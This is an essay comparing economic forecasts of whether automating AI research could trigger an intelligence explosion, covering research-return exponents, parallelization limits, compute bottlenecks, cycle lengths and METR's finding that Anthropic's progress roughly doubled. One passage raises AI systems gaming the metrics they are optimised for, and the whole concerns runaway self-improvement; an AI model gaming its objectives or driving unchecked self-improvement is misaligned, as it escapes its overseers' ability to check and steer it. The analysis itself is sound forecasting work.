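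*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a lambda of 0.75 for technology in general. In its conservative scenario, a decade of AI research raises technology to about 50 times its starting level, an advance that would otherwise take more than 300 years.

Thomas Kwa uses much lower values in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The exponents on labour and compute add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour accounts for 12 to 35% of the total. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1%, which makes their labour count for 100 times as much. With these exponents, that alone makes progress only 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

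| Forecast | Exponent on researchers | Speed-up from a million times as many researchers, other inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 32,000-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.3 (range 0.15 to 0.6) | 63-fold (8 to 4,000) |
| METR | 0.1 to 0.35 | 4- to 130-fold |

These exponents are largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for lambda's value, and Kwa calls the parameters "basically educated guesses". Naam says that studies predicting an explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments show, but some exceed the evidence much more than others. He measures gains as multiples of the gain from going from one agent to ten. On that measure, 100 agents gain 6.6 with an exponent of 0.75 and 3.0 with an exponent of 0.3. The lower figure is not far above the 2.6 that Wang and colleagues'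 teams reached on their most favourable task, though a score on one task isn't the same as the speed of research.

In these models, lambda, the exponent on researchers, mainly affects how fast an explosion would go. Whether progress accelerates at all depends on the return to research. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of that return is 1.2, with compute for experiments held fixed. At that value, each doubling of software quality takes about 3% less time than the one before if lambda is 0.3, and about 7% less if it is 0.6.

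Historical growth rates are a good guide to that return only if lambda stays the same as researchers multiply. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, a fall in lambda from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower the return from 1.2 to 1, and progress would stop accelerating. In one of their illustrations, the number of AIs grows from 30,000, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million, thinking at 120 times human speed.

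*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives one reason lambda might fall. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could do the most easily divided work first, leaving work that is harder to divide. The paper credits Phil Trammell for this point, and he has since built a model centered on the limits to dividing research.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least make everything twice, whereas two research teams with the same inputs may write the same paper. The second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

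Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, calls whatever makes this possible parallelization technology. His examples include Anthropic's agent teams and a factory simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. In his model,

useful research effort = the smaller of research input and what parallelization technology can absorb.

Suppose that lambda is 0.5 and a lab's tools can support at most 10,000 researchers. Growing from 100 researchers to 10,000 makes progress ten times as fast, but growing from 10,000 to a million adds no further speed. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's output per worker or machine in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

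The ceiling can rise as tools improve. Trammell thinks it has usually risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more. Automation could reverse this by making researchers plentiful very quickly. Once AI does all the research, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time its algorithms become twice as efficient.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the conventional models are right. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than ideas get harder to find, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, automation may raise the growth rate, perhaps by a lot, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

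His essay gives no numbers for these cases, but some can be calculated from Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, a return of 1.2. At that return, useful research effort must rise by 78% each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady, since 2^(1/1.2) is 1.78. Once a lab has hit the ceiling, the possibilities are as follows.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Result at a return of 1.2 |
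|---|---|
| 100% or more | Explosion, as in conventional models |
| Between 78% and 100% | Slower explosion |
| 78% | Steady growth |
| Less than 78% | Growth slows down |

At a return of 2, a 41% rise in the ceiling would sustain steady growth. Progress would not accelerate at a return of 1 or less, however fast the ceiling rose. An explosion on fixed inputs therefore still requires a return above 1, but that alone is no longer enough.

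Other models also include limits on research, but some of those limits disappear when AI can do every task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. If AI does 95% of the tasks and extra work on them cannot make up for a shortage of work on the rest, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort only 20-fold. If the extra work can partly make up for the shortage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit is 400-fold. At full automation there is no such limit, and the model still applies a constant lambda to research effort.

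In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, and get a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. Trammell's ceiling would remain even after AI had automated every task, so he thinks forecasts of timing are especially incomplete.

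A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would not matter if it were far above any realistic number. Kwa uses a similar argument to defend a constant exponent for computing power. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), labour and compute are complements, so unlimited compute does not bring unlimited progress. Kwa finds unlimited progress less implausible, and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters, so the choice of model hardly affects the forecast. This is a good defence of a forecast about when AI will automate research, but it works less well for Davidson and Houlden's illustration, where the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold after automation.

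### Experiments that have to wait

Trammell shows that a lab could not realistically use more chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Hardware that stored them all with today's technology would be so big that a beam of light setting out at the Big Bang would still have crossed only a tiny part of it.

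Labs therefore have to learn from some experiments before they choose the next. Each training run is also a long sequence of calculations, many of which depend on earlier results. More chips allow more runs at once, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each sequence.

Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in order, N researchers finish it

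1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one researcher. Take a project that would occupy one researcher for 100 days. Ninety of those days go on work that others could share, and ten go on a training run and the tests that follow it. Ten researchers finish in 19 days and 100 researchers in about 11, but a million researchers still need ten.

| Researchers | Speed-up if 10% of the work is sequential | Speed-up if lambda is 0.5 |
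|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1,000 |

The two rules give nearly the same result at 100 researchers, but their results differ a hundredfold at a million. A constant lambda could therefore describe human research teams reasonably well but be badly wrong about automated ones. This seems to be the best reason to take Trammell's criticism seriously even though no one has measured the ceiling.

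Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, so it overstates the limit in one respect. A bigger lab could test more ideas in the same ten days and get a better result by picking the best one, although the gain from each extra idea shrinks quickly.

The lab could also shorten the sequence. Cutting it from ten days to five would raise the limit from tenfold to 20-fold. AIs that think 30 times faster than people would shorten the time spent thinking, but if that made up two of the ten days, the limit would rise only to about 12-fold.

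Teams may not even reach Amdahl's limit. In one experiment in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, up to five agents shared coding jobs in which 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent, and the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. The teams still fell significantly short of the limit overall, although teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. When agents had to choose their own subtasks, they also had conflicts and spent effort communicating.

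### Coordinating the researchers

A million AI researchers would need to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Combining their results can lose information. Azhar and Warren, with Rohit Krishnan, found that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model. Finding better ways to coordinate is itself a research problem, and Trammell points out that it faces the same constraints as any other.

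He also gives reasons to expect AIs to coordinate much better than people. New copies of a model can start with the same context and the same weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Switching from human to machine researchers could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work at once. AI researchers will presumably also not leave to found competitors, and some economic models suggest that their staying would help progress a great deal.

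Identical copies, however, tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr together advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. He expects that fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI teams might then lose some of their advantage in coordination, because agents that have learned different things have more to explain to one another.

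The other offsetting factor Trammell gives is that each AI researcher can become more intelligent, and it may be the most important. A researcher with better judgement could choose better experiments and so need fewer rounds of them, whereas adding researchers can't reduce the number of rounds.

The AI Futures Project builds its forecast around this possibility. It expects any software-driven explosion to come mainly from better research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its model, better coding matters less as compute for experiments runs short. Some of its simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion stalls until the lab gets more compute. A low limit on the number of useful researchers would do little to rule out the fast outcomes.

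### Where Trammell and Naam disagree

Trammell still thinks that automating research and development will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that historical growth rates can't establish this by themselves and are an even weaker guide to when it would happen. He is more guarded about AI in particular. He says limits on parallel work might not even delay an intelligence explosion, but they help determine whether one happens, and hardly anyone has studied them. Naam sees similar limits as a reason to think a runaway is unlikely.

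Trammell and Naam differ partly because Trammell is writing about automated research in general and over the long run, while Naam is mostly asking what copies of today's models could do. Naam's scepticism about millions or billions of copies is also conditional on there being no breakthrough in how well agents divide up problems. In Trammell's terms, Naam doubts that parallelization technology will improve fast enough.

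Experiments on today's agents show roughly where the ceiling is now, but Trammell's three cases depend on how fast it rises, and the experiments are weak evidence about that. An explosion could still happen under a low ceiling if the ceiling doubled whenever efficiency did, while even a high ceiling would eventually prevent one if it never rose. Naam suggests that the limit may come from the structure of machine-learning problems themselves. If he is right, better coordination tools would raise the ceiling only slowly, but he hasn't measured this, and Trammell's "probably" isn't based on a measurement either.

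### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that number changes.

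The experiment has to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements, because a larger group gets further in the same time and so runs out of easy ideas sooner. One way to do this is to give a single agent as much total working time as a group. Suppose one agent cuts training time by 5% in a day, 100 agents cut it by 20% in a day, and one agent working for 100 days cuts it by 30%. The gap between 20% and 30% would be due to working in parallel. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would explain why the single agent gained only six times as much from a hundred times as much work. The comparison would fail if the single agent got stuck for other reasons, as agents working alone seem to have done on one of Wang and colleagues' tasks.

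In the paper behind his essay, Trammell also suggests looking at the improvements people have made to NanoGPT. If each improvement works on its own, researchers could have found them all at once, but if they work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them in order.

NanoGPT is a convenient test because it is small and easy to score, but that also makes it unrepresentative. Its training runs are far shorter than a frontier model's, so a lab that relied on the results would probably overestimate how many researchers it could use on its largest models. Measuring how the ceiling changes from one generation of agents to the next would be more informative than measuring its level for a single generation. At a return of 1.2, progress would keep accelerating after the ceiling is reached only if the number of agents that can usefully work together grew more than 2.5-fold each time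 algorithmic efficiency tripled.

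## Would fully autonomous AI researchers make the loop strong enough?

Naam claims that the feedback loop would stay too weak even if AIs did all the research themselves. But he bases his estimate of the shortfall on "our best current data", which come from labs where people still direct the work. In a lab without human researchers, AI would account for a much larger share of the research, and the strength of the loop depends heavily on that share.

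### How the loop strengthens as AI takes over

In the spending formula of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop's strength is a product of four numbers:

return to research × AI's share of research effort × γ × 6.5.

AI's share determines how much a rise in AI labour increases total research effort. Doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by about 7% if the share is 10%, and doubles it if the share is 100%. The last two numbers multiply to between 1 and 2, so doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as multiplying the number of AI researchers by between two and four.

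The diminishing returns Naam describes lower the return to research. He is right that automation wouldn't remove them, because ideas get harder to find whether humans or AI do the research. But automation would raise the share of research done by AI, and the loop strengthens in proportion to that share.

| AI's share of research effort | Loop strength at a return of 0.6 | At a return of 1 | At a return of 2 |
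|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06–0.12 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 33% | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.65 | 0.65–1.3 |
| 50% | 0.3–0.6 | 0.5–1 | 1–2 |
| 100% | 0.6–1.2 | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Cunningham and colleagues publish no such figures for an automated lab. The table applies their formula to larger shares, with gamma ranging from 0.15 to 0.3 in each cell. At a return of 1, a share of 10% reproduces Naam's shortfall of five to ten times. A share of 100% puts the loop at the threshold or well above it. So the shortfall measured in 2026 can't be assumed to hold for a fully automated lab.

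The weaknesses of the table's inputs carry over to its figures, and gamma might be quite different for models that do research by themselves. The table also leaves out limits on parallel work, which would lower the figures, and the feedback loops through revenue and cheaper inference, which would raise them.

AI's share of AI research does seem to be rising. Patel cites a report from Anthropic that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading that much of the work is not the same as contributing that much of the research effort, but the increase is still large. Models are also getting better at deciding what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Full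 automation is still some way off, though. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they do badly on complex debugging.

Even full automation would not bring AI's share to 100%, because autonomous AIs would replace the people in a lab but not the chips it needs for experiments. If AI took over the third of costs that now goes on researchers' pay and nothing else changed, the loop's strength at a return of 1 would be between 0.3 and 0.65. Naam's conclusion would still hold, but the loop would be only one and a half to three times too weak, and a return of 2 could make it strong enough.

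### Experiments still need chips

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill reach a similar result with a different method. They estimate the return to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates are above one, which would favour an explosion, but the uncertainty is so large that the true values could easily be below one. For language models, they also make a more direct estimate from OpenAI's growth. Each year, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled. If compute makes up two thirds of research, those figures give a return of about 0.96.

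All of these estimates apply when every input to research grows. If AI labour grows while the compute for experiments stays fixed, this helps only the third of research that consists of thinking. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below one and lowers the OpenAI estimate to about 0.32.

Their data could understate the return. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting academic research would therefore lower the growth in effort and raise the estimated return. But the OpenAI estimate would have to triple to reach the threshold, and ideas from outside the labs may be less useful if nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models.

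Dividing by three also assumes that AI's share of research stays at a third however many AI researchers there are. Whether it does depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers and experiments would be substitutes if clever enough researchers could work out most results in advance and run only a few tests. They would be complements if every new idea needed its own test, because extra researchers would then have to wait for chips.

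Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2 and chips become 10% cheaper relative to salaries, a lab will use about 20% more chips per researcher. If it is 0.5, the lab will use only about 5% more. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one.

The table covers a lab where thinking accounts for a third of research effort and research labour grows 10 or 100 times, with no added chips for experiments. A hundredfold increase is realistic to consider. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that today's data centres could match the output of millions of engineers if models were as good as mid-level engineers. Fewer than 10,000 people now do research on frontier AI.

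| | Substitutes (elasticity 2) | In between (elasticity 1) | Complements (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort with 10 times the labour | 3.0-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Research effort with 100 times the labour | 16-fold | 4.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| AI's share of effort after the hundredfold rise | 83% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Loop strength at that point, at a return of 1 | 0.8–1.6 | 0.3–0.65 | under 0.01 |

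If researchers and experiments are substitutes, AI's share rises as its labour becomes abundant, and the loop could well sustain itself. If they are complements, AI's share falls sharply, and a hundred times as much thinking barely helps. The lab could move chips from inference to experiments, but only until all of them were running experiments. Whether researchers and experiments are substitutes or complements therefore matters more than any plausible error in gamma or in the return to research.

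In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether researchers can substitute for experimental compute. They looked at how AI companies' use of each varied with their relative prices. According to Ho and Whitfill, the answer depends on one assumption. Researchers and compute come out as substitutes if experiments of any size are equally useful, but as very strong complements if researchers have to experiment near the scale of the largest training runs.

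The assumption matters so much because the largest training runs have been growing faster than the stock of chips. A lab whose chips grew 3.3-fold a year and whose largest runs grew 4.5-fold could run about a quarter fewer full-scale experiments each year. It would have more chips per researcher every year, even as the number of full-scale experiments per researcher fell.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They point to poor data and to uncertainty about whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of training runs. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then measure each team's progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper.

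OpenAI quickly reused the chips freed from Astra, which is some evidence that chips and researchers are complements, but it shows only that chips were scarce given the researchers OpenAI had. Better researchers might get more out of each run. In a lab with a fixed stock of chips, the largest training run would also stop growing, so the number of full-scale experiments the lab could do would at least stop falling.

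### The case for an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose Forethought study puts the return to research above one, argued in 2025 that automated research probably could start a software intelligence explosion. According to 80,000 Hours, their side of the argument depends on whether doubling the effort that goes into AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, makes the algorithms at least twice as good. If it does, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality on the same chips, and those researchers can double the quality of the algorithms again.

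Davidson, Halperin and colleagues turned this into a model in 2026, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out. The AIs do research as well as people do, and the number of AI researchers is the number of chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Putting this into Jones's equation in place of research effort gives

growth rate = (chips × A)^b ÷ A^(1−a).

With the number of chips fixed, A has exponent *b* in the numerator and 1 − *a* in the denominator. Growth speeds up if *b* is greater than 1 − *a*, or equivalently, if the return to research, *b* ÷ (1 − *a*), is above one.

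The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this is a model of an explosion in labour, in which the AIs become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also research how to make itself smarter. In the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, an efficiency gain that only adds copies corresponds to a gamma of about 0.15, the bottom of their range. At the top of the range, the same gain is worth twice as much.

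The simple version of the model doesn't treat experiments separately, so the return looks like the only thing that matters. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 does allow for experiments, since it counts thinking as only half of research. The remaining factors in the formula must then multiply to 2.4, as they would with a return to research of 1.2 and a gamma of 0.3. With a return of 1 and a gamma of 0.15, the result for the same lab would be about 0.5. So the two groups differ by a factor of more than two even when they agree about the role of experiments, and nobody has data good enough to choose between them.

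Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year. According to 80,000 Hours, algorithmic progress has let labs run more than three times as many models on the same chips each year, so three years of it would turn 10 million AI workers into about 270 million. The workers would also be more capable. Three years is longer than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

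A burst on this scale doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. If automation immediately made progress six times as fast but left the total elasticity at 0.6, progress would then slow down as algorithms improved. The lab would still make nearly three years' worth of progress in the first year, measured at the old rate, and about 1.2 years' worth in the second. In that case, Davidson's most likely outcome and Naam's weak loop could both be correct. They would diverge over the following years, when a self-sustaining loop would keep getting faster and a weak one would fade.

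### Is AI research as checkable as mathematics?

Everything so far assumes that AI can do the research. Patel expects that it soon will, by analogy with mathematics. He bases the analogy on a claim, which Smith quotes, that in every field where people can check the answers and give AIs thousands of rounds of practice, AIs have gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field.

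In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition. A year later, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026, they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps ones that nobody had seriously attempted. The Navier–Stokes proof followed within months.

In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AIs can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AIs solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. He also thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures may be worth little to them. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, and have needed little new theory to find them. Patel mentions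 the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes somebody could have invented two years earlier. Patel expects persistent AIs with a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields to find many such missed opportunities.

This seems right about most of the work in AI research. The harder question is whether anyone can easily check the results. Patel and his colleague Max Farrens discuss a comment by Cindy Wu in their exchange about objections to the essay. She argues that somebody has to define a metric before an AI can optimize for it, and that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game.

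Patel answers that good measures already exist. One is a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Others would be how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. An AI might game any one of these, but better learning methods tend to improve results on many tasks at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating text and images.

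He also denies that the need for better data will hold up automated research. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which machine-learning researchers develop without expertise in any other field. If so, an automated researcher could do this work too.

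These replies address what to measure but not how much compute each measurement takes. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, but testing a new model design may take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help less with basic designs than with work that takes little compute to check.

OpenAI's spending gives an idea of how many rounds of practice a lab can afford. The money it spent on compute for experiments in 2024 would have paid for nine experiments as large as all those final runs put together, 900 at a hundredth of that size, or 9,000 at a thousandth. A lab can therefore afford thousands of rounds of practice only if very small experiments are informative.

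Small runs are sometimes enough, and labs routinely use them to predict the results of larger ones. But some improvements show up mainly in large runs, and an AI that practised on small ones might overlook them.

Patel's analogy is therefore stronger as a forecast of when AIs will become good researchers than of how fast research will go after that. An AI could learn good judgement from thousands of small experiments and then apply it to large ones, much as people do. But it would still have to wait for the large runs to finish, even if AIs already work about ten times as fast as people, as Patel says in the passage Smith quotes.

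Some people who know the field well expect automation to bring narrower gains. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train on many chips at once. He expects this to make experiments far easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models, and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable relative to good execution. Patel expects skill at AI research alone to be enough. He thinks an AI with only that skill could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and so become general.

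Specialists disagree less than these arguments might suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a conversation between Ege Erdil, who has argued that compute could hold back automated research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Asked how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's estimate is lower than Patel's essay implies but too high to treat as negligible.

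### Growth without limit needs ever shorter cycles

Capability would reach infinity on a definite date only if the cycles in which AIs build better AIs kept getting shorter. This holds even if the optimists are right that AI will do all the research, that experiments won't hold it back and that the loop's strength will be well above one.

Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease. Each cycle adds only a finite amount, so growth without limit by some date requires infinitely many cycles before that date. The lengths of all the cycles must therefore add up to a finite total:

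T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞.

If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite. If the cycles take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but so slowly that the total time has no limit, which makes an explosion in the strict sense impossible.

How much each cycle achieves hardly matters compared with how quickly the cycles shorten. In one extreme example from Ord, the length of the nth cycle shrinks as 1/n, and each cycle multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity in finite time. In his other example, cycle length shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to capability. Capability then does reach infinity in finite time, because the total of these shrinking gains has no upper limit.

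So any minimum cycle length, however short, rules out growth to infinity. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops are quick, since an AI needs only seconds to rewrite the instructions and tools around it. But those are a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and Ord expects the gains to run out unless the model itself improves. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson considered AIs that keep shortening their own training, but don't suggest this could go on forever.

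Full automation would shorten the cycles, perhaps by a lot, but not to anywhere near zero. This supports Naam against the most literal version of Good's argument, but does much less to rule out a fast, finite rise. If the shortest possible cycle were a month and each cycle doubled algorithmic efficiency, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. At the recent pace of tripling each year, the same gain would take more than seven years.

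In a scenario Ord considers plausible, progress starts at the steady rate that human research sustains. As AIs take over the research, cycles shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much higher rate, then slows as algorithms or hardware approach their limits. The growth rate rises only during the transition, so a lab in the middle of it could easily mistake the rise for the start of an explosion.

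The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude from the loop's present strength, because whether growth ends in an explosion depends on how the loop behaves along the whole path, including at levels of capability no one has reached. Ord counts an elasticity below one as limited evidence against an explosion and an elasticity above one as limited evidence for it. He suggests also watching how the elasticity changes over time, and how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

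## Is AI progress already speeding up?

If the feedback loop were strong enough to cause runaway self-improvement, AI progress would be getting faster. In September 2026, Naam wrote that he saw no sign of this. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Naam's comparison with AI 2027

The contents list of Naam's September essay includes the line "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration", but the link attached to that line reads "runaway acceleration". Denying runaway acceleration is easier to defend than denying any acceleration, because progress can speed up without running away. The essay also compares measured progress with AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AIs take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent.

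Naam (2026) extended this comparison on 21 November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. He then compared these estimates with AI 2027's forecast and with forecasts that extrapolate METR's chart by converting a model's ECI score into the time horizon it implies.

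| Forecast of the 80% time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, same models | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion, best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The forecast in the last row is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

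These figures are a serious problem for anyone who treats AI 2027's horizons as a forecast of unaided work in a real lab. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because a gap in ability can be huge even while ability is growing at an increasing rate, and four months at one company is a short period for judging a trend.

The 80% standard is also very sensitive to requests that no one could fulfil, an objection Naam lists under "Impossible Tasks". If 15% of requests can't succeed whatever their length, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. METR's benchmark largely avoids this problem because people have completed its tasks.

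Public capability scores gave Naam better support. After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the best ECI scores had risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024. Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Most of the evidence against that view comes from models Anthropic had not released.

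### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse its requests for information.

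METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions, such as those about how task difficulty varies, produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

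When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says the Anthropic estimate could also be too high if Anthropic's models are overfitted to the benchmarks or if its earlier progress was unusually slow.

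Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Since even the lowest estimate is above one, this is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weak evidence for any particular number.

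Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which Anthropic withheld on the grounds that they could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

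In the opening of his November essay, Naam doesn't dispute METR's finding, but he criticizes the redactions as "irresponsible" for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He says his critique uses little or nothing from Anthropic because OpenAI has released much better data. One objection he lists is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others. If it is, slow growth in OpenAI's internal horizon and fast growth in Anthropic's capabilities could both be real.

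Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research had been lower than METR's, although a company about to sell shares might want its progress to look fast. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing that month, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. In August, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

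The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of progress as an early warning threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed that threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

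METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Staff disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

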